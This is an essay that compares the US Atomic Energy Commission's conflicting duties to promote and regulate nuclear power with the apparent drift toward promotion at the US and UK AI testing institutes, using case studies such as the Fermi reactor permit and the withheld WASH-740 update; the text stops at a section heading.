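# Promoting and overseeing the same technology: the Atomic Energy Commission and the AI safety institutes

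## What does it mean for a safety body to drift towards promotion?

Governments sometimes give one agency the jobs of promoting a new technology and guarding against its dangers. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to help build a civilian nuclear industry and also protect the public from it, until Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different agencies. The government institutes that the United States and the United Kingdom announced in 2023 to test advanced artificial intelligence now raise a related worry. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names, and critics suspect that their work is also shifting, from checking the technology to promoting it.

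Congress created the AEC in 1946 and put five commissioners in charge of what was then nearly a government monopoly on atomic energy, most of it military. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists three jobs the agency had after Congress rewrote the law in 1954, which were making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting against the hazards of that power. The AEC could compel companies, which needed a construction permit from it to build a reactor and then a licence to load fuel and start the reactor up. An outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reviewed each application, but the commissioners decided. The licensing work later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which dates its own start to January 19, 1975.

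The AI institutes have no power comparable to withholding a licence. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a survey of the British, American and Japanese institutes, lists a lack of regulatory powers among their shared traits.

The US institute is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. It started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes that order. The office's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence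 (CAISSI)*, calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security (in cyberattack or biological weapons, for example) and looks for backdoors in foreign systems. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It cannot compel anyone, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that neither federal agencies nor the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) have any legal duty to listen to it.

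The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work would not change. Its purpose, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, is to build up scientific evidence on the most serious risks of AI so that policymakers can keep the country safe. It tests models before their release, with the developers' consent. In September 2026, according to reports recounted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers pending an American review. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation. Testing would remain voluntary under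 the government's plans that month for stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans held "no new regulatory power" and put no duty on developers.

One reason to compare the nuclear and AI cases is to argue for optimism. Humanity has come through eighty years of nuclear technology, the argument goes, even though oversight came late. The bombs fell on Japan in August 1945, Congress asked for civilian safety rules only in 1954, and the United States had no separate nuclear safety regulator until 1975. With AI, two governments had announced bodies for the safety of advanced systems by the end of 2023, sooner after people recognised the danger. The objection is that a body founded quickly can also be turned to another purpose. Carvao (2025) interprets the 2025 renaming of the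 American body as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

### Dual mandate, promotional drift, regulatory capture

Critics of a safety body often reach for the word "capture" whatever the trouble is. It helps to keep three conditions apart.

A body has a dual mandate when a law or an official instruction requires it both to advance an activity and to protect the public from its dangers. Promotional drift, a descriptive label rather than an established term, occurs when an oversight body's aims or conduct shift over time towards advancing the thing it oversees. Regulatory capture is the state in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates, and it can happen to a regulator that has no promotional duty.

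Suppose a country of islands has a Ferry Office whose inspectors can order unsafe ships to stay in port. Its founding law requires it both to keep passengers safe and to increase ferry traffic. These duties conflict when an inspector finds a worn rudder on the only ship that serves the outer islands. The director may well ground the ship, and do the same in every later case, but the office still has a dual mandate because its mandate comes from the law, not from what she does.

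Suppose the law no longer includes the traffic duty, so the office only inspects. A new transport minister, keen on tourism, renames it the Ferry Growth and Standards Office, brings in a director from the tourist board and wants an annual report that opens with the number of new routes. Inspectors still find worn rudders, but owners now get two weeks to repair them while the ship keeps sailing, where before it stayed in port. This is promotional drift, and it happened without any ferry company asking for it.

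A ferry safety office can be captured without any change to its law, name or minister. The largest ferry line, wanting a softer rudder rule, might draft the new text, offer consulting work to retiring inspectors, and lobby the director until she accepts the line's own rudder reports in place of an inspection. The office would then be working for the line, even though nobody in government particularly wants more ferries.

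The differences affect which remedy would work. Moving the traffic duty to another ministry would end the dual mandate, but it would do nothing about a ferry line that drafts the rules, and little about a minister who can rename the office when he likes. The conditions can also overlap. If the ferry line persuaded the minister to change the name, the office has drifted partly because of the industry.

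Capture is the hardest of these charges to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it therefore needs to say what the public interest was, and give evidence that regulation shifted away from it and that the industry worked for that shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited from a regulator's decisions is not enough, because coincidence, mistakes or what they call bureaucratic drift could have the same result.

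The usual evidence that an industry has captured its regulator can be thin. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission in charge of it would lean, as it aged, towards the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign that railroads captured the commission, but it proves only that one interested observer expected them to.

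Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. A Ferry Office that lets worn rudders pass but still stops ships with rotten hulls is probably weakly captured.

Promotional drift is slightly easier to establish. It requires the same account of the public interest and the same evidence of a shift, but the push may come from a minister, a president, a legislature or the staff themselves, and no company need be involved. There must also be some sign that a wish to advance the technology lay behind the change, because budgets shrink and reports go unpublished for many other reasons.

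From 1954 the AEC had a statutory duty both to promote and to regulate nuclear power, so the question is which duty gave way when the two conflicted. The AI institutes were set up for safety, so the question for them is whether they have moved towards promotion. Capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense fits the institutes awkwardly, since they write no binding rules and grant no licences that a company could bend in its favour. A company or a minister could instead influence the evidence, by affecting which models the testers examine, which dangers they test for, and who can read the results.

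### Five routes into the safety work

A wish to promote a technology affects safety only when it influences the people who do the safety work. It can influence them mainly through the body's stated purpose, its budget, the appointment of its leaders, control over what it publishes, and the power to overrule its technical staff.

This checklist is similar to one for regulators in general from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which covers role clarity, transparency and accountability, finance, leadership and staff behaviour. The OECD's guidance draws on a survey of 48 regulators and concerns undue influence from any side, whether industry, government, politicians or outside interest groups. The five routes concern only the wish to advance the technology, but they also apply to bodies with no power to regulate.

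A safety body's stated purpose tells staff what to work on and gives managers grounds for refusing other work. If the purpose grows to include the success of the industry, helping companies sell their products becomes part of the job and competes with testing for the same staff. A purpose is harder to change when it is written in statute. An act of Congress set out the AEC's duties, and only Congress could alter them. The US institute's responsibilities are not in any statute, according to Transformer, so the executive branch can revise them by itself. *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), a report by nuclear safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, treats the basic principles of regulatory independence as part of the legal framework for nuclear regulators. Comparing successive lists of a body's official tasks gives better evidence of drift than a new name,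 which is weak evidence on its own.

**Budget.** A safety body with too little money tests fewer models, or tests them less thoroughly, whatever its purpose. If one appropriation funds both promotion and safety, the body can move money from safety to promotion without anyone announcing a change of policy. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer, which adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year and the British budget at almost six times that. CAISI has far less money on either estimate, but a small budget does not by itself show a promotional aim, because legislators also underfund offices out of thrift or inattention. A transfer of money from testing to promotion would be much stronger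 evidence.

Whoever appoints the head of a safety body can choose someone who already wants the technology to spread, and then has no need to give instructions. Removal matters just as much, since a director who can lose the post over an unwelcome finding has a reason to avoid one. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) lists both the appointment and the removal of leaders among the matters on which a regulator needs clear policies. Control over leadership can also be used for reasons other than promotion. When the White House removed a new head of the US institute after four days in April 2026, Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. That is political interference and may well damage the institute's work, but hostility to one AI company is different from a wish to promote AI.

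Publishing an adverse report is one of the few ways an institute can put pressure on a company it has no power to order around. Customers, journalists and legislators can act on a finding only if they see it. Control over publication therefore matters more for the AI institutes than for a regulator that can refuse a licence and keep its reasons private. Testers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as those of an unrepaired security hole. The signs of drift are who decides what to withhold and whether results that embarrass developers go unpublished more often than results that flatter them. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments. If so, officials outside the institute control what it publishes, but the halt alone does not show why they intervened.

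**Overruling technical staff.** Somebody above the experts usually has the last word, and reasonably so, because engineers can estimate a risk but how much risk the public should bear is partly a political choice. Overruling them becomes a problem when a superior sets a finding aside because it would slow the technology down, and a worse one when no outsider can learn that the finding existed. If an institute has no formal decisions to make, officials can simply go ahead without it. Transformer describes something like this in the Commerce Department's decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, where the institute's evaluations seem to have had little influence. That decision restricted the models, so promotion can hardly explain it, but the same neglect could as easily favour a release. The AEC is a clearer example because its commissioners did have a formal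 decision to make. In 1956 they approved a reactor near Detroit despite the written doubts of the ACRS.

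## How did the Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs affect its safety decisions?

The commissioners who approved the reactor near Detroit were working under a law that was two years old. The previous law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, had made atomic energy a government monopoly, and no company could own a reactor. The AEC owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it, and it controlled the technical information (Buck, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). Private firms took part only as contractors. Even some of the most conservative members of Congress supported the monopoly. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) attributes their support to the legacy of the wartime bomb project and to anxiety about the Soviet Union.

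By the early 1950s the AEC, several utilities and the responsible committee of Congress all wanted civilian reactors. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) explains that they worried about long-term fuel supplies and feared that the Soviet Union would develop such reactors first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore let private utilities own reactors under an AEC licence. The act directed the AEC both to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy and to write rules that would protect the public from radiation.

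Congress didn't tell the AEC how to weigh promoting nuclear power against keeping it safe. A rule quoted in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross, 1976) required the AEC, before issuing a construction permit, to find "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at its site "without undue risk" to public health and safety. The five commissioners who decided how much risk was undue were also the people Congress expected to get a nuclear industry going.

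John Palfrey, a Columbia law professor who had worked on the AEC's legal staff, noticed the conflict between its two jobs early. He wrote in 1956 that Congress had "tried to have its cake and eat it, too" and that the commission would constantly face conflicting considerations. He became a commissioner in 1962.

The AEC began its promotional work by offering companies free research in its laboratories, subsidies for their own research, and seven years' use of government fuel without the usual charge. Meanwhile, its small regulatory staff drafted the licensing rules. According to Walker, the staff's basic aim was to protect the public without requirements so heavy that they would put investors off.

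Congress supervised the AEC through one body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and by the early 1960s it authorised the AEC's entire budget. Most agencies answer to several committees and can play them against each other, but the AEC answered to only one. The committee wanted safe reactors, but it also wanted them soon. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the government build six nuclear plants itself, because private industry was too slow, and the House narrowly defeated their bill. For much of the next fifteen years the committee complained that AEC licensing was holding up the industry.

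### The Fermi reactor

The plant near Detroit, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. The Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by the utility Detroit Edison, wanted to build it on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. There was little experience with breeders, and part of the core of a small one in Idaho, which had produced a token amount of electricity in 1951, had melted in November 1955.

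In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the AEC that it didn't have enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC treated the letter as an internal paper. Congress heard about it from a dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, and when the Joint Committee asked for a copy, the AEC offered one only if it stayed confidential. The commission issued the permit on August 4.

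The commissioners did have an argument for the permit, which was provisional and allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it. To get an operating licence, the company would have to submit a final report showing reasonable assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public. Experiments could continue during construction, and if they turned out badly, the company would lose its money but nobody would be hurt.

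Three trade unions did not trust that sequence. They argued that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property, and on August 31 they asked to intervene in what became the first contested licensing case under the 1954 Act. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, the union side eventually had a list of forty purported reactor accidents to support its case. The AEC heard the unions and in May 1959 kept the permit in force with amendments. A year later, the federal appeals court in Washington set the permit aside in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States* (1960).

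The dispute then came down to when the AEC had to settle the safety question. The unions wanted it settled before construction, because a regulator would find it very hard to refuse a licence to a finished plant. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the AEC. The majority held that the AEC could leave the definitive safety finding until the operating licence, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justices Douglas and Black dissented, for much the same reason the unions had given.

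Later licensing practice gives the dissenters some support. Gross reports that the AEC rarely denied a permit or licence, and that utilities had spent heavily on land, equipment and design before the public hearing. But the regulatory staff spent about a year on each application before the hearing, so refusals may also have been rare because the staff made applicants fix problems first.

The Fermi reactor began running in 1963. In October 1966 a metal plate came loose inside it and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident supports the ACRS's point that in 1956 nobody knew enough about how such a reactor might fail. It does not prove that the committee was right about the danger to the public, since the radioactivity stayed inside the plant.

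### What Congress and the AEC changed inside the agency

The Joint Committee was more annoyed by the secrecy over the Fermi letter than by the permit, and its 1957 remedy targeted the secrecy. Congress made the ACRS a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and required the AEC to publish the ACRS's reports. It also required a public hearing on each application, whether or not anyone objected. The commissioners could still reject their outside experts' advice, but the public could now find out when they did.

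In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency. Until then the regulators had reported to the commissioners through the general manager, who also ran the divisions that developed reactors. After the change, a director of regulation, Harold Price, reported directly to the commissioners.

Gross records that critics of these changes conceded that the agency had separated the regulators from the promoters on the organisation chart, but the five commissioners still controlled both. People who intervened in the hearings complained of a "stacked deck", because the regulatory staff had usually settled its differences with the company before the hearing and appeared on the same side. Intervenors also had little money and little technical help. The separation also left the AEC's research on reactor safety with the division that developed reactors, so the regulators depended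 on the promoters for much of their evidence.

### How bad an accident could be

Companies would not build large reactors unless somebody insured them. Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill, under which the government would pay for accident damage beyond what private insurers would cover, and the Joint Committee asked for an estimate of the damage an accident could cause. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which did civilian research for the AEC, produced the estimate in 1957 as report WASH-740.

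Its scientists assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. For a plant producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, their worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The AEC published these figures with a reassurance that such an accident was unlikely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, that reassurance was based on a poll of experts. Congress passed the bill with little debate. The total cover was $560 million, eight per cent of the worst-case property damage.

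The act was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield casually asked whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before it sought an extension, and a commissioner said yes. Walker recounts the next year from the agency's own files. Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, chaired the AEC committee that worked with Brookhaven. Some members expected a milder result than in 1957 because engineers had since added safety devices. But the Brookhaven team would not count on devices that might fail in an accident, and the new plants were several times larger. One of its estimates was 45,000 deaths. Radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and the damage might reach $17 billion.

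These results put the AEC in an awkward position. If the worst accident looked mild, Congress would have no reason to renew the insurance. If it looked as bad as Brookhaven thought, local opponents and the coal lobby would quote the figures against every new plant.

The AEC hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would balance the frightening consequences, so Beck asked a consulting firm to estimate it. The firm looked at 1,500 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) and was 95 per cent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. A standard calculation gives about the same figure. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − p) raised to the power 1,500, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.002. The firm thought that the real risk was smaller, but the record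 was too short to show it. At one in 500, a country with fifty reactors could expect a catastrophe every ten years. Beck's own draft also cited expert judgement that the chance might be as low as one in a billion, but there was very little evidence other than opinion for where the risk fell between those two numbers.

Beck suggested splitting the work into a short general summary, which would go to Congress first, and a detailed technical report some months later. He also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, whose members asked the AEC to keep the results from the public. Palfrey, by now a commissioner, objected. In March 1965 he told his colleagues that by considering reactors in cities while arguing that manufacturers still needed government insurance, the AEC was in effect calling the risk small enough for large populations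 to bear but too large for the companies.

Palfrey lost the argument and then went along with the decision. In June 1965 the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter that gave no figures. He wrote that the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report, and that this made extending the insurance more necessary. Holifield had approved a draft of the letter. When David Pesonen, an opponent of a proposed reactor in California, asked Palfrey for the new study, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was contemplated. That October, Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing it. The working papers did not come out until 1973.

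Walker argues that scientists lost little when the AEC withheld the update, because it contained no important advance in method. That seems right about scientists, but the people who lived near proposed plants and the members of Congress who voted on the insurance needed the estimate. The AEC had given the industry an account of the estimate but refused to give one to these two groups. Walker also calls the decision to withhold the update ill-advised and inept, and concludes that the agency's commitment to nuclear development compromised its regulatory programme.

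### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limits

The next dispute was about the small amounts of radioactivity that all nuclear plants release in normal operation. The AEC's rules, which followed the recommendations of expert bodies, allowed a member of the public to receive a radiation dose of up to 500 millirem a year. The average across a population could be up to 170 millirem, somewhat more than most people get from nature.

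John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the AEC's own laboratory in Livermore, California, where Gofman had built up the biomedical research. In 1969 they argued that if everyone in the United States received the permitted average dose, it would cause many thousands of extra cancers a year, about 32,000 in their revised estimate. They asked the AEC to cut the limit by 90 percent. They assumed that harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, so a tiny dose given to 200 million people would still cause a calculable number of cancers.

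The AEC rejected the estimate and defended the limit. Its one good argument was that nobody expected the whole population to receive anything near 170 millirem, because actual releases were a small fraction of what the rules allowed. Gofman and Tamplin answered that the AEC could then lower the limit without losing anything. The quarrel became personal and public. Tamplin lost most of his staff, and Gofman lost AEC funding and left the laboratory in 1973. They called this retaliation, which the AEC denied. We can't tell who was right from the sequence of events alone, because laboratories were cutting many programmes in those years.

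While the AEC was disputing Gofman and Tamplin's figures, it moved towards their conclusion that radiation limits should be tighter. In June 1971 it proposed design targets for ordinary power reactors that would keep the dose at the plant boundary to about 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the old individual limit. Their criticism was not the only cause. Minnesota had already tried to impose much stricter limits on a plant at Monticello, and the AEC's regulatory staff knew that existing plants could meet tighter ones. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that exposure at the 170-millirem limit would likely cause several thousand cancer deaths a year. This was well below Gofman and Tamplin's estimate, but the committee agreed that the limit was needlessly high.

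In this case the public got a stricter rule fairly quickly. The conflict between the AEC's duties affected how the agency treated its critics more than it affected the final limit. The AEC spent much of its effort discrediting two of its own scientists over a change that was cheap to make.

### Emergency cooling

Cooling was a harder problem because a stricter rule could cost the industry a great deal. When a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water escapes as steam and the chain reaction stops, but the fuel still gives off heat because its radioactive products keep decaying. Unless fresh water reaches the fuel quickly, the zirconium tubes that hold it (the cladding) heat up and react with the steam, which releases more heat and some hydrogen and makes the cladding brittle. If the tubes shatter, the fuel collapses into a heap that water can't get through, then melts.

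By 1966 the regulatory staff and the ACRS realised that in the largest new plants molten fuel might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps in water if a cooling pipe breaks. Nobody had tested such a system in a real reactor accident, and the ACRS wanted a vigorous research programme. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to do this, but by early 1970 the decisive experiments had slipped to late 1974. The AEC was moving money from research on ordinary reactors to the breeder reactor, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted most. Walker puts annual spending on the ordinary-reactor research at over $30 million in the mid-1960s and about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

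In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small-scale tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long (a real one is twelve feet). Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break that had caused the simulated accident. The model was crude, with one cooling loop where commercial plants have two to four, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail, but the computer programs the industry relied on had not predicted the result. Meanwhile, scientists at Oak Ridge, another AEC laboratory, were finding that fuel cladding became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or after thirty-five minutes at only 1,950. The manufacturers claimed it was safe up to 2,700.

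The AEC tried to keep the news inside the agency while a task force of senior regulatory staff investigated, and at first it did not tell even the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* broke the story in May 1971. At the time, eight of the twelve researchers working on the supporting tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of funds, and the test equipment was in pieces. Seaborg asked the White House budget office for emergency money and got $2 million, though one of his senior managers thought $30 or $40 million was necessary.

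In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the commission issued interim rules. They required that in an accident the cladding stay below 2,300 degrees and no more than one per cent of it react with water or steam. Designers also had to assume that the water injected in the first phase of an accident would miss the core. Walker thinks the haste was mainly political, because the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, more than fifty applications were waiting, and President Nixon had just announced his support for the breeder. But the rules did restrict the companies, and two reactors in Florida faced an estimated cut of 7 or 8 per cent in peak output.

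The regulatory staff was split. Some members of the task force did not trust the computer programs, and two AEC engineers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, wrote that the programs could not predict how the cooling systems would perform well enough to give a clear basis for licensing. The head of nuclear safety at Oak Ridge told the AEC that his staff doubted whether a limit of 2,300 degrees would prevent brittleness under all conditions. Outside the agency, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, called for a halt to new operating licences. The AEC had written the interim rules largely to reassure licensing boards, but in December 1971 the board for the Indian Point II plant in New York announced that it did not have enough information to grant a licence.

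To settle the question, the AEC held a national hearing from January 1972 to July 1973. The economist Daniel Ford and the physicist Henry Kendall, both of the Union of Concerned Scientists, led the questioning for a coalition of citizens' groups. They obtained internal memos and questioned AEC witnesses about them, which made the staff's private doubts part of the public record. Several Oak Ridge scientists testified that they did not think the interim rules were conservative enough.

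In December 1973 the AEC lowered the permitted cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees and limited oxidation to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness. The oxidation limit probably matters as much as the temperature limit. Oak Ridge had found that damage depends on time as well as temperature, and the depth of oxidation reflects both, so a tube that stays moderately hot for half an hour can exceed the oxidation limit without ever reaching 2,200 degrees. The manufacturers had thought the old rule strict enough, but the critics thought even the new one was too lax. The change came three years after the Idaho tests and gave the dissenters inside the AEC part of what they had asked for.

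### Whether the AEC sacrificed safety

Ford set out the critics' case in *The Cult of the Atom* (1982), which draws on the AEC's internal files. He argues that the agency's leaders had decided nuclear power would go ahead, and that they hid their own experts' doubts and licensed the plants anyway. The withheld ACRS letter, the unpublished update of WASH-740 and the AEC's silence about the Idaho tests all fit that account.

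The NRC's historians describe people who took safety seriously under heavy constraints. Mazuzan and Walker's history of the early years returns repeatedly to the AEC's effort to protect the public adequately without rules that would hold back the industry. Their later colleague Thomas Wellock takes a similar approach, and *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024) draws much of its account of these years from the earlier books. The three historians' work is therefore closer to one line of research than to three independent opinions. The NRC also paid for it. Walker says that he had complete access to the documents and that the agency did not interfere, and his verdict on the WASH-740 affair is more critical than one would expect from an agency's own historian.

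The two sides agree on much of what happened, including the concealment, but they disagree about why it happened and whether the plants were less safe as a result.

The historians have solid evidence that the regulators could resist the industry and that the AEC had not simply given up on safety. The regulatory staff refused to accept reactors in large cities when manufacturers said they already knew enough to build there. The staff also defended research that the manufacturers called pointless, and imposed the interim cooling rules even though Milton Shaw, the AEC's own head of reactor development, complained that the rules were too strict.

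When the AEC lacked evidence about safety, it nearly always let construction continue. It gave the Fermi company a permit before the experiments, and it kept issuing construction permits while the cooling tests fell years behind schedule. Beck defended this by saying that the AEC had never been able to answer every safety question and allowed for this by assuming very pessimistic conditions. That is a reasonable engineering policy if the research catches up, but much less so if the agency issuing the permits keeps moving the research money elsewhere, as the AEC did.

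It is also hard to say how far the officials were hiding a danger they believed in. Seaborg told Nixon in 1971 that the chance of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate", and he seems to have meant it. Someone sure that reactors are safe will regard an alarming worst-case figure as misleading and withhold it with a fairly clear conscience. Such conviction may have done more harm than cynicism would have, because a commissioner who knew he was taking a risk would at least have wanted the test results.

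The accident record doesn't settle whether the AEC's two jobs made its safety decisions worse. No accident at a licensed power reactor killed a member of the public in the AEC's time, and the country's best-known reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened under its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But only eleven commercial plants were running in the spring of 1971, and a record that short would probably look the same whether the yearly risk of catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a million.

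An agency that only regulated would also have faced some of the pressure. The Joint Committee would still have complained about slow licensing, and utilities short of generating capacity would still have wanted their plants. The duty to promote nuclear power gave the commissioners a reason to agree with them.

### How the promotional duty reached the safety work

One of the five routes by which a wish to promote can affect safety work is an agency's stated purpose. That route was open at the AEC from the start, because Congress had included promotion in its founding duties for civilian power. The term "promotional drift" doesn't describe this dual mandate well, since the AEC did not move towards promotion over the years. If anything, its regulation became stricter between 1956 and 1973, as outsiders learned how to use the hearings.

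Budget decisions clearly damaged safety research, but the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power explains only part of the damage. The costs of the Vietnam war and of President Johnson's social programmes led the budget office to hold down the AEC's research spending, and officials there asked why the agency needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe. The contractor in Idaho also managed the test reactor badly. But with the money that remained, Shaw put the breeder ahead of safety research on the reactors that utilities were building, and the commissioners supported him. The regulatory staff did not have a large enough budget of its own to make up the difference.

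There is the least evidence that the commission's two jobs affected safety decisions through appointments. Presidents chose commissioners who believed in nuclear power, as might be expected for an agency that Congress had told to develop it. In 1971, the year of the cooling crisis, Seaborg co-wrote a book predicting nuclear power cheap enough to transform the poorer parts of the world. But none of the four cases was decided by a president or commissioner removing a head of regulation for being too strict, and Price held that post throughout the 1960s.

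Control over publication comes up in three of the cases, and the conflict of duties is easiest to prove there because officials wrote down their reasons. AEC staff wanted to withhold the 1965 figures because opponents of nuclear plants would use them. The industry also asked the AEC not to publish the figures, and the AEC withheld them. This is the closest the AEC came to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. By their test, however, the industry's request must have caused the decision, and the AEC's own reactor development division had been arguing against publication before the trade association saw the drafts. The commissioners might well have made the same decision without the request.

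The commissioners openly set aside expert advice only over the Fermi permit. After 1957 the law made doing so embarrassing, and disagreements moved to an earlier stage, where they were harder to see. In 1971, for example, the commissioners issued rules on emergency cooling before their task force on the subject had any final findings to reject.

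## Why did Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974?

In the summer of 1971, barely a month after the interim rules on emergency cooling came out, the AEC lost a lawsuit over how it applied the National Environmental Policy Act to reactors. The act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh environmental harm before making major decisions. The AEC had spent most of a year writing rules to apply it, and those rules required little. A licensing board did not have to examine environmental effects unless someone raised them at the hearing. On matters such as water pollution, the AEC would accept another agency's certificate instead of making its own assessment.

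Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules in the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 1971 the court held that they did not comply with the act. Judge Skelly Wright's opinion, quoted by Gross, called the AEC's reading of the law a "crabbed interpretation" that made a "mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to review the environmental effects of each plant itself, including plants already under construction, and licensing slowed while the staff caught up.

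Courts had nearly always deferred to the AEC, and in 1969 one appeals court had praised its "highest degree of care, caution and expertise". Now a court had found the agency reluctant to obey a law that might delay reactors. The judges did not rule on reactor safety or on the AEC's dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, but critics already suspected the agency of the same reluctance about safety.

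James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, became chairman of the AEC that August. According to Walker and Wellock's short history, he persuaded his colleagues not to appeal the ruling. In October he told a meeting of industry executives to stop expecting the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles. Its job, he said, was to act as a referee for the public.

A chairman could change the agency's attitude but not its duties under the 1954 Act, so a later chairman could have gone back to the old policy. Schlesinger left early in 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency. His successor, Dixy Lee Ray, continued in the same direction and took reactor safety research away from Milton Shaw's development division that year, but the managers of that research still worked outside the regulatory staff.

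### The loss of public trust

Meanwhile more citizens were joining licensing hearings as intervenors, which let them offer evidence and question witnesses. Gross writes that the AEC did not object at first because it hoped to calm what it saw as irrational fears, but then realised that the intervenors had come because they thought the agency was not doing its job. Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper, who spent a year studying these groups, found that most members were not hostile to technology, but also found a deep distrust of experts and government decision makers.

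The hearings did little to reduce that distrust. Ebbin and Kasper estimated that opposing a plant cost about $100,000 on average, while a utility might budget $500,000 to $1 million for its own case. Nearly every nuclear expert worked for the industry or the AEC and had reason to fear losing a job or a grant by helping a plant's opponents.

In January 1972 six environmental organisations asked a federal court to split the AEC and to stop all licensing until it was split. They argued that the 1954 Act violated the constitutional right to due process because an agency with a duty to promote reactors could not give opponents of reactors a fair hearing. In April 1975 the court dismissed the case without deciding the question, because Congress had already split the agency.

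Courts had embarrassed the AEC, but none was going to break it up, and other judges were less receptive than the Calvert Cliffs decision had led intervenors to hope. In 1973 the appeals court in New York upheld a contested operating licence and expressed confidence in the AEC's review. Only Judge James Oakes, in dissent, objected that the same agency decided on licences and promoted atomic power.

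### Reorganising for energy

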